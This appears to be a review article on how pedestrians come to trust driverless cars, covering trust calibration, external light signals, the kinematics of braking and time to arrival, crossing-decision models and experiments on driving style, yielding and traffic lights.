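# How pedestrians judge whether to trust a driverless car: yielding, speed and signs of awareness

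## What does it mean for a pedestrian to trust a driverless car?

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself without a person supervising, and a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of one has to judge whether it will stop. Suppose a woman is standing at a crossing without traffic lights as an AV approaches at 50 km/h. The driver's seat is empty, so she can't make eye contact with a driver. She can see how far away the car is, how fast it is going and whether it has begun to slow. A strip of light along its roof may also come on. She has a few seconds to decide whether to step out.

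The driverless car a pedestrian meets is probably a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers on public roads. SAE, an engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A robotaxi is Level 4, which means it needs no human driver, but only within a limited area or set of conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. Many studies ask about Level 5 cars even so. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, showed 212 people a two-minute video about Level 5 vehicles and then asked about crossing in front of one. People who have just learned about a car that can drive anywhere have some reason to trust it more than a car with limits.

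### Trust, risk and the act of crossing

Researchers in this field commonly take their definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See had pilots and plant operators in mind. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) applied the definition to pedestrians, whose goal is to cross the road. They are uncertain whether the car will stop, and they are the ones who get hurt if it doesn't. According to Motamedi and colleagues, a pedestrian relies on the car to detect her, recognise that she means to cross, stop, and stay stopped until she is across. She may be confident that the car can brake but doubt that it has detected her.

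Perceived accident risk is how likely and how serious a pedestrian thinks a collision would be, whatever the actual odds. It depends on more than the car. She may trust the AV and still think the crossing dangerous because a human driver is overtaking it in the next lane, or distrust it and see little danger because it is far away. Perceived safety, the feeling of being out of danger, is roughly the opposite of perceived risk, and questionnaires often don't separate the two; Motamedi and colleagues define safety partly by how risky people think the crossing would be. *Wait or cross?* (2026), on pedestrians who meet platoons of automated trucks, treats trust and risk perception as separate but linked variables, on the expectation that too much trust lowers perceived risk.

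Crossing is an action, so it is distinct from trust. Lee and See rely on an older framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. A pedestrian who believes the car is slowing trusts it, intends to cross and steps off the kerb. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next, and people can also cross without trust. A pedestrian who is late for a train may run across in front of a car she doesn't trust. *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, an interview study from the early 2020s, describes a virtual-reality experiment by Deb and colleagues (2020) in which many people set off before the automated vehicle had stopped and then rushed across. Deb and colleagues took the rush as a sign of distrust.

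Pedestrians can also trust driverless cars and still wait to cross, so a long wait at the kerb is poor evidence of distrust. In a 2019 experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues, thirty people, nearly all students, walked on a treadmill through a virtual street, carrying balls from one side to the other while driverless cars drove past. When they trusted the cars more, they waited longer before crossing, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people who trusted the cars felt less hurried. But traffic lights may explain the result instead, because half of the conditions had them, and they both raised trust and gave people something to wait for. The statistical model linking trust to waiting had trust as its only predictor, so it could not separate the effect of trust from that of the lights.

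### Where the trust comes from

A common scheme sorts the sources of trust into three layers, and *Examining pedestrians' trust* applies it to pedestrians. Dispositional trust is a person's long-standing tendency to trust AVs, regardless of the particular car or street, and it varies with age, gender and culture. Lee and See note that disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as familiarity grows. They also warn against equating it with gullibility. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1993), people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the other participants. Among the 30 participants in the treadmill experiment, general propensity to trust predicted almost nothing once the model included driving style and traffic lights. That is a weak test, though, because young people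 from one university differ little in disposition.

Situational trust changes with a pedestrian's surroundings, such as a traffic light, the number of lanes or other people already crossing, and with her own mood and attention. She may trust the same car less when she is holding a child's hand.

Before a pedestrian meets an AV, her learned trust is based on news, hearsay and the maker's reputation, and each encounter can then change it. For most people it is still nearly all hearsay; respondents in Motamedi and colleagues' study rated their experience with Level 5 vehicles at 1.67 on a five-point scale. Pedestrians also draw on their experience of human drivers, which varies greatly by place. Zhuang and Wu (2014), cited in the interview study, observed five crossings without signals in Beijing and found that between 3.5% and 12.9% of drivers gave way. Someone who learned to cross there will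 rarely expect an approaching car to yield, whether or not it has a driver.

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on differently, into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A pedestrian at the kerb sees only a few seconds of the car's performance, so any beliefs she has about its process and purpose were formed beforehand.

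### Calibrated trust and overtrust

A pedestrian can trust a driverless car more or less than it deserves. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capability, overtrust when it exceeds that capability, and distrust when it falls short. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. When resolution is poor, a person trusts a much better car only slightly more. Specificity matters if, for example, a driverless car detects people well at noon and badly at dusk. A pedestrian who trusts it equally at both times can't have calibrated trust at both, even if her trust is right on average.

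Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, write that people come to overtrust a system by underestimating either how likely it is to fail or how bad the failure would be. They distinguish overtrust, a mistaken assessment, from overreliance, a poor decision that may result from overtrust or from inattention. A pedestrian who overtrusts an AV typically believes that it will always stop.

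Overtrust is more dangerous than distrust. A pedestrian who overtrusts a car that is not going to stop may be killed, whereas distrusting a car that has already stopped delays her by a few seconds. Lee and See still count distrust as a failure, because it leads people to forgo the benefits of the automation.

Whether trust is excessive depends on how the car performs, which experiments sometimes fail to consider. Jayaraman and colleagues raise the problem of overtrust because their more trusting participants entered the road closer to the cars and spent more time crossing without the right of way. But they also report that the simulated cars always stopped for a person on the road, so much of that trust was warranted. The same behavior in front of a real car might well be overtrust.

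### Motion, lights and messages

A pedestrian at a crossing can judge a particular car by implicit cues and explicit signals. Implicit cues come from the car's motion, such as its speed, distance, braking or position in the lane. Explicit signals are messages given by anything else, such as a horn, an indicator, or a driver's nod or wave. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction. When nobody is at the wheel, pedestrians can still use the car's motion but no longer have a driver's nods and waves.

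Designers have tried to fill the gap with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a light, display or sound on the outside of an AV that communicates with people nearby. An eHMI can give three kinds of signal. A driving-mode signal, such as a lamp that is lit whenever the car is driving itself, gives a pedestrian no information about her own situation. An awareness signal shows that the car has detected a particular person. An intent signal shows what the car is about to do, such as stop.

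Pedestrians can easily confuse a car detecting them with a car intending to stop, which can be dangerous because a car can detect somebody and drive on. In *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) gave people separate statements about expecting the car to recognise them and expecting it to stop. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up because it is yielding to another pedestrian further along, so even a true signal of intent may not be meant for the person who sees it. An unlit eHMI may also carry information, and *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* examines whether it discourages people from crossing.

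### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask pedestrians about it. Jayaraman and colleagues reworded an established scale for trust in automation and averaged six ratings from 1 to 7, on competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith. Kaleefathullah and colleagues used one statement each about trust, risk and comprehension, which participants rated from 1 to 10 after every crossing. Single statements are short enough to repeat over 50 trials, so researchers can see how trust changes. But Kaleefathullah and colleagues asked about trust in the vehicle's "behavior and appearance" together, so a person who trusted the braking but not the light could not rate them separately.

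Most trust scales come from research on people who use automation, but a pedestrian does not use the car. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) therefore builds a scale for people on foot from a survey of 436 pedestrians. Its seven constructs include the car's respect for traffic law and its care for people's safety. The factors that such questionnaires produce can vary between samples. Nordhoff and colleagues report that a questionnaire by Deb and colleagues (2017), designed around five factors, produced three in its first sample, five in a French sample and a different three in another French sample. Nordhoff and colleagues' own initial list of items, which they tried on 136 people in Germany, counts letting the vehicle pass first against trust and deliberately stepping into the road in front of it towards trust. In Lee and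 See's terms, these are actions or intentions rather than trust, so researchers cannot use a score that includes them to show that trust makes people cross.

The alternative is to infer trust from behavior. Researchers ask whether a person would be willing to cross, or they record when she steps out. Kaleefathullah and colleagues measured the seconds from the start of the trial until the participant entered the road, using only trials in which the car yielded. Such measures don't depend on people knowing how much they trust the car, but they also reflect hurry and habit. The choice of measure also matters, because trust may be related to some behaviors and not others. In the treadmill experiment, greater trust was associated with letting the car come closer and watching it less, but had no detectable relation to how fast people walked across.

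### What each kind of test can show

*Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* uses video, the most controlled method. Every participant sees the car approach in exactly the same way, which makes video well suited to studying how people interpret a signal. It is weak evidence about when they would step out, because they do not walk anywhere.

Virtual reality lets participants walk, and it lets researchers change one thing at a time and stage failures that would be irresponsible to stage on a road. *Virtual Reality Study on Pedestrians' Perceived Trust in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Ilic, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), for example, examined driving behaviour in one study and explicit signals in another. But virtual reality is less realistic than a road. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded 7 of their 60 participants for walking in front of cars that were not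 stopping, which one of them did in 17 of 18 such trials. The other 53 behaved more plausibly, but they also knew that nothing could hit them. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) reviews comparisons with real streets. Walking speed and crossing time responded to traffic much as they do outdoors, but people in one comparison judged vehicles to be going faster in the headset than in reality. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) measured this mismatch directly by running the same encounters at an existing crosswalk and in a digital copy of it, with 18 people.

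If trust requires vulnerability, as in Lee and See's definition, a participant wearing a virtual-reality headset is mostly reporting how much she thinks she would trust the car, because the simulated car can't injure her.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden or disguised person drives a real car that participants take to be automated. Jayaraman and colleagues describe one by Fuest and colleagues in which the driver wore a costume that looked like a car seat. Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) used the method to test a light signal in *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*. The method works well for studying how people react to an apparently empty car, but it cannot show how they react to the way an automated car brakes, because a human is braking. Some participants may also see through the disguise.

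Tests with real driverless cars, and observations of them in traffic, involve realistic motion and real danger. Because of that danger, researchers cannot make the car fail on purpose. When a pedestrian hesitates, an observer across the street also does not learn why.

Interviews can show why pedestrians trust or distrust a car. *Examining pedestrians' trust* took 36 people in China through five virtual crossings and then asked how each feature of the car and the street had affected them. The interviewers wanted answers in terms of trust, distrust and overtrust. People can report trust and distrust, but overtrust is harder to report because it depends on how the car really performs, and a person who knew she trusted the car too much would presumably already have lowered her trust.

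## How do pedestrians tell from a car's motion that it will stop?

As a car approaches, a pedestrian at the kerb sees its image grow. In principle, that growth is enough to work out when the car will arrive, even though she can't measure its speed or distance. The psychologist David Lee explained how in 1976, and *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) applies his geometry to a person waiting to cross.

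### Time to arrival and its rate of change

A car of width w at distance d fills a visual angle of roughly w/d. If the car is moving at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of roughly wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and leaves the time to arrival, τ:

τ = (w/d) ÷ (wv/d²) = d/v

The quantity τ is the number of seconds a car would take to reach a pedestrian at its present speed. A car 40 m away and travelling at 10 m/s has a τ of 4 seconds. Researchers also call τ the gap, and say that a pedestrian accepts a gap when she crosses in front of the car.

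A single value of τ gives no hint of whether the car will stop, because a braking car and a cruising car can have the same τ. The difference lies in how τ changes. As a car brakes, its distance shrinks at the rate v and its speed shrinks at the rate a. Differentiating d/v gives the rate of change of τ, written τ̇:

τ̇ = (−v × v + d × a) / v² = −1 + ad/v²

At constant speed a is zero, so τ̇ is −1 and the time to arrival falls by one second every second. If a car brakes just hard enough to stop exactly at the pedestrian, its stopping distance, v²/2a, equals d, so ad/v² is 0.5 and τ̇ is −0.5. A car with τ̇ above −0.5 will stop short of her if it keeps braking at the same rate. If τ̇ is between −1 and −0.5, the car is slowing but will reach her unless it brakes harder.

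In a simulator experiment on cars whose lights and motion gave conflicting signals, a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) began braking at 2.24 m/s² when it was 43 m from the pedestrian. It stopped 3 m short of the pedestrian after about six seconds.

| Time since braking began | Distance | Speed | τ | τ̇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 43 m | 13.4 m/s | 3.2 s | −0.46 |
| 2.1 s | 20 m | 8.7 m/s | 2.3 s | −0.41 |
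| 3.5 s | 10 m | 5.6 m/s | 1.8 s | −0.29 |
| 4.3 s | 6 m | 3.7 m/s | 1.6 s | 0 |
| 4.6 s | 5 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.7 s | +0.25 |
| 5.3 s | 3.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.3 s | +2.5 |

When the car starts braking, τ̇ jumps from −1 to −0.46, barely above the value at which the car would stop right at the pedestrian's feet. It then hardly changes for two seconds. The time gap keeps shrinking for more than four of the six seconds before it starts to grow, even though the car is yielding the whole time.

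If a car brakes steadily, the point at which the gap starts to open depends only on how far short the car stops. For a stopping margin of m, v² = 2a(d − m), and substituting this into the formula gives τ̇ = −1 + d/(2(d − m)), which contains neither speed nor braking rate. τ̇ reaches zero when the car's distance is twice its stopping margin, which is 6 m in this example and would be 12 m for a car that stopped 6 m short.

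### Why slowing is hard to see from far away

The jump in τ̇ at the start of braking is numerically large, but the pedestrian has to detect it in a small image. Suppose the car in the example is 1.8 m wide. One second after it starts to brake, it is 30.7 m away and its image is 3.4° wide. If it had kept its speed, it would be 29.6 m away and its image would be 3.5° wide. In both cases the image is growing faster than it was a second earlier.

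Errors of vision make the difference even harder to see. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a pedestrian who judges a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. The pedestrian's estimate of this angle has a random error of the same typical size at every distance. For eyes 1.6 m above the road, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the judged distance by about 10 cm when the car is 10 m away and by nearly 2 m when it is 43 m away. After one second of braking, the car in the example is only 1.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been, so the error can easily hide the effect of the braking.

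In *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023) tested how soon pedestrians notice a car slowing. They used a Jeep that drove itself along a test track in Italy at up to about 13 km/h, with a safety driver in the seat. Twenty-four employees of a Fiat research centre raised an arm as soon as they noticed it slowing. They noticed sooner when the car was closer, and their responses varied more when they had stepped forward with it about 20 m away than at 10 or 15 m. Some raised an arm before the braking had begun, so they were guessing or had misread the motion. In separate trials, participants raised an arm when they felt safe to cross. At 20 m, most did so before the car had started to brake, so they would have crossed without knowing whether it was going to yield. At 13 km/h, though, a car 20 m away is still several seconds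 from reaching them. Earlier studies that Horn and colleagues cite found that people detect braking more quickly when the car is slower and brakes harder, so pedestrians may take longer than these participants to notice braking in a car travelling at 50 km/h.

### What people read from braking

Tian and colleagues studied how people interpret a car's braking and whether they use it when they cross. Thirty adults stood in a University of Leeds simulator, a room whose walls and floor displayed a street with a single lane 4.2 m wide. An empty saloon approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h and was 3 or 6 seconds away when the participant turned to look.

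Each participant faced 36 approaches by a car and either walked across or let it go by. In a third of the approaches, the car kept its speed. In another third, it braked from the start, at between 0.62 and 2.69 m/s². In the rest, it held its speed for 1.5 or 3.4 seconds and then braked more sharply, at between 1.55 and 5.72 m/s². Cars that braked always stopped 2.5 m short.

When the car kept its speed and was 3 seconds away, hardly anyone crossed in front of it. From 6 seconds away, more than half did. When the car braked, everybody crossed eventually, but at two quite separate times. Tian and colleagues counted a crossing as early if the person set off while the car was still beyond a certain distance, between about 20 and 37 m for the 6-second gap depending on its initial speed. These are the early crossings for that gap, out of 60 trials in each cell:

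| | 25 km/h | 40 km/h | 55 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 32 | 36 | 37 |
| Braking from the start | 31 | 43 | 44 |
| Braking late | 31 | 33 | 44 |

The car's behaviour made no statistically reliable difference to these numbers, although a car that braked from the start had been slowing for about four seconds by the cut-off. People who crossed early seem to have based their decision on the size of the gap. Those who stayed did respond to the braking. More of them set off while the car was still rolling if it had braked from the start, but they tended to wait until it had stopped completely if it had braked late.

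Afterwards the same people watched 72 clips of the approaches, each cut off at one of four points, and said whether the car was stopping for them or passing. They were better at recognising that a car was stopping when it braked from the start than when it braked late. τ̇ can't explain this difference, because both cars stopped 2.5 m short, so once both were braking they had almost the same τ̇ at any given distance, however hard they braked. Tian and colleagues suggest that people add up the signs of slowing over time, and that they see those signs for longer when a car brakes early.

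Participants also took low speed as a sign of yielding. When a car at a steady 25 km/h was 6 seconds away, nearly 90% of them said at first that it was stopping. When it was 3 seconds away, 65% said so. Two thirds of the approaches in the experiment did end in a stop, so participants who had noticed this and were guessing might say "stopping" about that often. The 65% is therefore weak evidence that they misread the car's motion, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the nearly 90%, or for the fall in "stopping" answers as speed rose.

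These estimates apparently did not drive early decisions to cross. People were more likely to cross early in front of a faster car, yet less likely to think it was stopping. For late crossings, the estimates and decisions did match. People more often judged slower cars to be stopping, and they set off sooner in front of them. Tian and colleagues conclude that pedestrians actively estimate what the car is doing, at least when it is near. But their evidence is a match between averages from two separate tasks, and people who simply reacted to low speed and a slowing image, without judging what the car would do, would produce the same match.

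### Why people go early or wait until the car has nearly stopped

In several experiments, pedestrians mostly crossed either soon after the car came into view or when it had almost stopped. In *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021) attribute this pattern to how τ changes as the car brakes. A pedestrian who judges the gap large enough crosses at once. One who judges it too small waits, and the gap shrinks further because τ keeps falling during braking. Shortly before the car stops, τ rises sharply and she crosses.

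The peaks matter for any study that treats crossing as a sign of trust. A pedestrian who crosses early in a long gap would get across even if the car never braked, so she hardly needs to trust it. If she crosses after the car has stopped, she only has to trust it to stay still. The few crossings between the peaks depend most on trust. At a normal walking speed of 1.31 m/s, a 4.2 m lane takes just over three seconds to cross, but the gap in the worked example falls to 1.6 seconds, so anyone who steps out then is relying on the car to keep braking.

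Speed complicates the early peak. At a given time to arrival (τ), a faster car is farther away and its image grows more slowly. Four seconds from the pedestrian, the image of a 1.8 m wide car widens by about 1.2° per second at 20 km/h and 0.4° per second at 60 km/h. The faster car may therefore look less threatening, although it would do more harm. *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions* (Theisen, Schießl and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which people accepted shorter time gaps from faster cars, leaving themselves less time to correct a mistake. In the paper's online experiment, 135 people watched videos of cars moving at constant speed and pressed a key to cross or to wait. The model that best described the timing of their answers included an initial bias towards one answer, which suggests that people's first impression of the car's distance quickly influences their decision.

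Pekkanen and colleagues attribute the effect of speed to habit. A pedestrian used to traffic at 50 km/h assumes that speed, so she overestimates the time she has when a car is faster. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect may not be a bias. Their simulated pedestrian, trained by trial and error to cross quickly without being hit, learned to accept shorter gaps from faster cars because that was the best it could do with unreliable vision.

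#### Do people respond to the braking itself?

A car that brakes harder stops sooner and farther away, so its gap opens sooner. People who cross earlier in front of it may be responding only to the gap. In the headset experiment that Pekkanen and colleagues analysed, 20 people pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Some of the cars began 32 m away at 50 km/h and stopped either 4 m or 8 m short. By the formula above, the gap starts to open after about 2.5 seconds if the car stops 4 m short and about 1.4 seconds if it stops 8 m short. People did press earlier for the car that stopped 8 m short, but this alone doesn't show that they had recognised its braking.

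To separate the two explanations, Pekkanen and colleagues built an evidence accumulation model, in which a noisy running total rises while the situation favours crossing and falls while it doesn't. The person crosses when the total reaches a threshold. The total depended on τ, on distance, and on τ̇ + 1, which is zero at constant speed and positive when the car brakes. Without the braking term, the model fitted the button presses clearly worse (its log-likelihood fell from −400.9 to −417.6), because people crossed sooner than the gap alone would predict. With the fitted weight, braking in the worked example has the same effect as an extra 0.3 seconds to spare when the car starts braking, and an extra 0.7 seconds when it is 5 m away.

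This is decent evidence that people respond to deceleration itself, though it comes from only 20 people, whom the model treats as identical. It doesn't establish that they perceive τ̇. Pekkanen and colleagues say that their participants may have used other visual information that roughly varies with it, and Tian and colleagues call τ a contentious cue. Wang and colleagues fitted their own model to the same button presses, using noisy vision and a learned policy but no running total. It also predicts earlier crossing when the car stops farther short of the pedestrian.

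*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. In several comparisons, these models described the timing of people's responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what people see at one moment, but they did not consistently perform better than other kinds of model. Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled their participants, and most did not test the model on new data. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that can handle several lanes of moving traffic and can hesitate, run or step back. Although it has to infer a car's acceleration from noisy estimates of distance, it sets off earlier when a yielding car is slower or stops farther away. These effects go in the same direction as in people,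 but the model does not match people's exact timing.

Street data fit the two-peaked account less well. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) analyses the trajectories of 284 human-driven vehicles up to the moment a pedestrian stepped into their path. In 34% of cases, the driver had slowed enough for τ to rise before the pedestrian stepped out. The paper suggests from this that people tend to cross only when the time available is growing, but it was not growing in the other two thirds of cases. It is also unclear who was responding to whom, since a driver may slow because a pedestrian has already started to move.

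### Planning motion that shows what the car will do

Designers can make a car's motion easier for pedestrians to read. Tian and colleagues recommend that AVs brake early, while the gap is still large, and avoid approaching people at a steady low speed. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes a braking pattern meant to show pedestrians how confident an AV is about yielding. The car brakes, speeds up a little and then brakes to a stop, instead of slowing steadily at 1.7 m/s². While it speeds up, τ̇ drops below −1 and the gap closes faster than it would at constant speed.

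Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, build the pedestrian's likely reaction into the planning of the car's speed. Their software, developed at the Honda Research Institute in Germany, generates many possible speed profiles for the next few seconds and discards those the car couldn't drive. It predicts when the pedestrian would cross under each remaining profile, then picks the one with the best total score for passenger comfort, the car's progress, and the pedestrian's progress and waiting time.

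The planner bases its prediction on two curves. One gives the probability that a pedestrian accepts a gap, which is 50% at a τ of 5 seconds and rises with longer gaps. The other gives the probability that she accepts the car's behaviour, which is 50% when τ̇ is +0.5. The planner averages the two probabilities, weighting the gap at 63% and the behaviour at 37%. It assumes that she looks and decides again once a second until she crosses, so a yielding manoeuvre has to last long enough for her to notice it.

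On the second curve, a car that brakes just hard enough to stop at the simulated pedestrian's feet has a probability of only 15%, against 7% for a car that isn't braking. Ordinary braking therefore does little to persuade her to cross. The car must slow so much that the gap visibly grows.

Amann and colleagues ran the planner with a car at 10 m/s and the pedestrian at three distances:

- **At 30 m**, a gap of 3 seconds, the car keeps its speed. The model predicts that she will wait for it to pass, and stronger braking would cost comfort without making her much more likely to go.
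- **At 40 m**, a gap of 4 seconds, the car yields, and it slows sharply enough early on to push τ̇ above zero for a while.
- **At 90 m**, a gap of 9 seconds, the car speeds up slightly, because the model predicts that she will cross almost at once whatever it does.

The car therefore brakes conspicuously only in ambiguous cases, where it has room to yield but the gap is too short for a pedestrian to cross without some sign that the car will yield. If she doesn't cross when the gap is long, the planner recalculates as the car gets closer and can then make it brake more visibly.

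Amann and colleagues have so far tested the planner only in simulation, not with people. They based the two curves on earlier studies and took the weighting from Pekkanen and colleagues' model. The simulated pedestrian represents an average person, with no allowance for someone slow or cautious. It also judges the car afresh at each look, whereas the Leeds participants seem to have built up an impression of the car over several seconds. The planner's cost function has no term for right of way, so the car could drive past someone who legally has the right to go first.

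The planner's handling of slow cars is also doubtful. It treats a steady speed as no sign of yielding, and at short gaps it relies on the pedestrian to understand that the car won't stop. But when a car was 3 seconds away at a steady 25 km/h, 65% of the Leeds participants at first said it was stopping. Hardly any of them stepped out, so the short gap seems to have kept them from crossing even when they misread the car.

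## Do speed and driving style change how far pedestrians trust the car?

A pedestrian can recognize that a car is stopping and still trust it less because of how it stops. If it brakes late and hard, she may doubt that it will stop next time. Jayaraman and colleagues explain such effects through uncertainty, which they define as lacking the information to predict what someone or something will do. In their account, trust rises as uncertainty falls.

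A pedestrian can get some of the information she needs from how the car drives. Late, hard braking leaves her uncertain for longer than early, gentle braking, so it should lower her trust. She can also see from a traffic light who has to stop. The light should raise her trust and reduce the effect of aggressive driving, since she can expect a driverless car to obey a red light even if it drives aggressively.

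Predictability can raise a pedestrian's trust in an AV only if she predicts that it will stop. An AV that never gives way is easy to predict, but no pedestrian would trust it to let her cross. The findings of *Uncertainty on Display* fit this. Participants viewed an AV more favourably when it displayed high confidence about yielding than when it displayed low confidence, even though a low-confidence display also gives pedestrians information.

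### Three driving styles in virtual reality

Jayaraman and colleagues tested the account in their 2019 treadmill experiment. Participants crossed a one-way street with two lanes, where AVs approached at 56 km/h, 3 or 5 seconds apart. The cars drove in one of three styles:

| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacts to a pedestrian | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
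| Time to arrival at that distance | 3.2 s | 1.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Speed past someone waiting at the kerb | 14 km/h | 25 km/h | 56 km/h |
| Distance from the pedestrian when stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Participants' rating of its aggressiveness (1 to 7) | 2.67 | 3.44 | 4.24 |

An aggressive car didn't slow for someone waiting. It always stopped for someone in its path, but it began to brake only when it was 10 m away. To stop 1 m short of the person, it would have to brake at about 13.5 m/s², well above the 8 m/s² that the paper lists as the car's maximum acceleration. A real car on ordinary tyres could not brake that hard, so anyone who trusted a real car driven this way would be overtrusting it.

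Each participant encountered every driving style both with and without a traffic light, and rated their trust after each of the six conditions. Trust averaged 5.68 out of 7. It was lower when participants thought the driving was more aggressive (correlation −0.47) and higher when there was a light (correlation +0.33). Given the spread of the ratings, trust fell by roughly 0.3 points for each extra point of perceived aggressiveness and was roughly 0.7 points higher at crossings with a light.

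The full statistical model also supported the predicted interaction. The coefficients were −1.08 for perceived aggressiveness, +0.41 for the traffic light and +0.40 for the combination of the two, and all three were statistically significant. The positive interaction means that aggressive driving reduced trust less where there was a light. The sizes of these effects are less certain than their signs, because the text of the paper gives them as −0.17, 0.53 and 0.38. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that driving behaviour did not affect trust at all where there was a light, but the interaction shows only that the effect was smaller.

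The evidence about driving style is weaker than it looks because the model's main predictor was how aggressive the driving seemed to participants. The style the researchers assigned had a correlation of only −0.08 with trust. Someone who disliked a car for any reason could have rated it both aggressive and untrustworthy. The experiment therefore shows that people distrust driving they find aggressive, but it is much weaker evidence that changing how a car brakes would change their trust. The result for traffic lights is firmer because the researchers decided where the lights were, although 28 of the 30 participants were students.

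#### Trust, gaze and distance

In conditions where average trust was higher, participants let the car come closer (a coefficient of −0.38 on the logarithm of the distance) and jaywalked for longer (0.17 on the logarithm of the time). But the models used only six trust values, the average for each condition, so they can't show that a more trusting person let cars come closer. As with waiting times, traffic lights could also explain the distance result, because cars waiting at a red light are only a few metres from the people crossing.

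The researchers correlated trust with the share of time participants spent looking at different parts of the scene. When trust was higher, participants looked less at approaching cars while crossing, with correlations of −0.34 for normal driving and −0.25 for aggressive driving. The correlation was not reliable for defensive driving. Higher trust also went with more staring straight ahead while waiting (correlations between 0.24 and 0.42). Across the three styles, however, participants looked most at the defensive cars, for 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the aggressive ones. Looking time is a poor measure of distrust unless researchers allow for the fact that slow cars stay in view for longer.

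Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that an AV could estimate a pedestrian's trust from her gaze and waiting time, and drive more aggressively if she seems to trust it too much. With correlations of this size, the car would misjudge many individuals, and would then drive aggressively towards someone who might be about to step out.

### Stopping distance and speed

Older people may judge braking differently from students. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, by Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), 20 younger and 20 older people, with average ages of 25 and 67, watched an AV yield in virtual reality. They rated its safety from 0 to 100 but did not cross. Both groups gave higher ratings when it stopped 5 m away than when it stopped 2 m away. The older group also rated the yielding as safer when watching from the kerb than when sitting in a moving simulator of the car,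 while the younger group's ratings hardly differed. Older people may notice harsh braking less when they see it but don't feel it.

There is little direct evidence on how speed affects pedestrians' trust. The three driving styles in the treadmill experiment all used the same approach speed, so the results can't show the effect of speed. *Wait or cross?* summarises a 2024 survey in China in which 589 people watched virtual videos. They were more inclined to wait when the car was faster or closer, and people who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross. People might wait for a fast car because it looks dangerous, even if they don't trust it less.

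*Wait or cross?* also summarises a 2021 virtual-reality experiment in Leeds with 20 people. The time gap and the car's yielding mattered most to whether they crossed. Trust was not significantly linked to crossing, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest link. The results raise the possibility that driving style affects crossing mainly through what pedestrians see at that moment.

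### Watching an AV give way

Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, used a real vehicle on campus roads in Bristol that were closed to the public. An adapted Land Rover drove itself with a safety driver on board. People who mostly walked or cycled watched from the footway, while members of the research team played a pedestrian with a pushchair and a cyclist. People who mostly drove sat in the car. After each manoeuvre, everyone rated their trust in it from 0 to 10. These are the averages for 95 people:

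| | Nobody to give way to | Gave way to a pedestrian | Gave way to a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | 8.4 | 8.1 | – |
| Overtaking a parked car | 7.7 | – | 8.2 |
| Right turn into a side road | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

The AV yielded whenever it had to and drove on only when the road was clear, so the study can't show how much trust an AV loses by failing to yield.

Parkin and colleagues found that people trusted the AV more after watching it wait for an oncoming cyclist before passing a parked car. They had expected trust to rise whenever the AV gave way, but it fell slightly at the zebra crossing and showed no reliable difference at the side road. The 27 people who took part as pedestrians showed the same pattern, with trust falling from 8.5 to 8.2 at the zebra crossing and rising from 7.6 to 8.2 at the parked car. The researchers suggest that trust fell at the zebra crossing because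 seeing a person on it reminded participants of the risk.

Alternatively, giving way may reassure people only where they had some doubt. The AV has to move into the opposite lane to pass a parked car, and trust was lowest there when nobody was coming. Observers have little reason for doubt at an empty zebra crossing.

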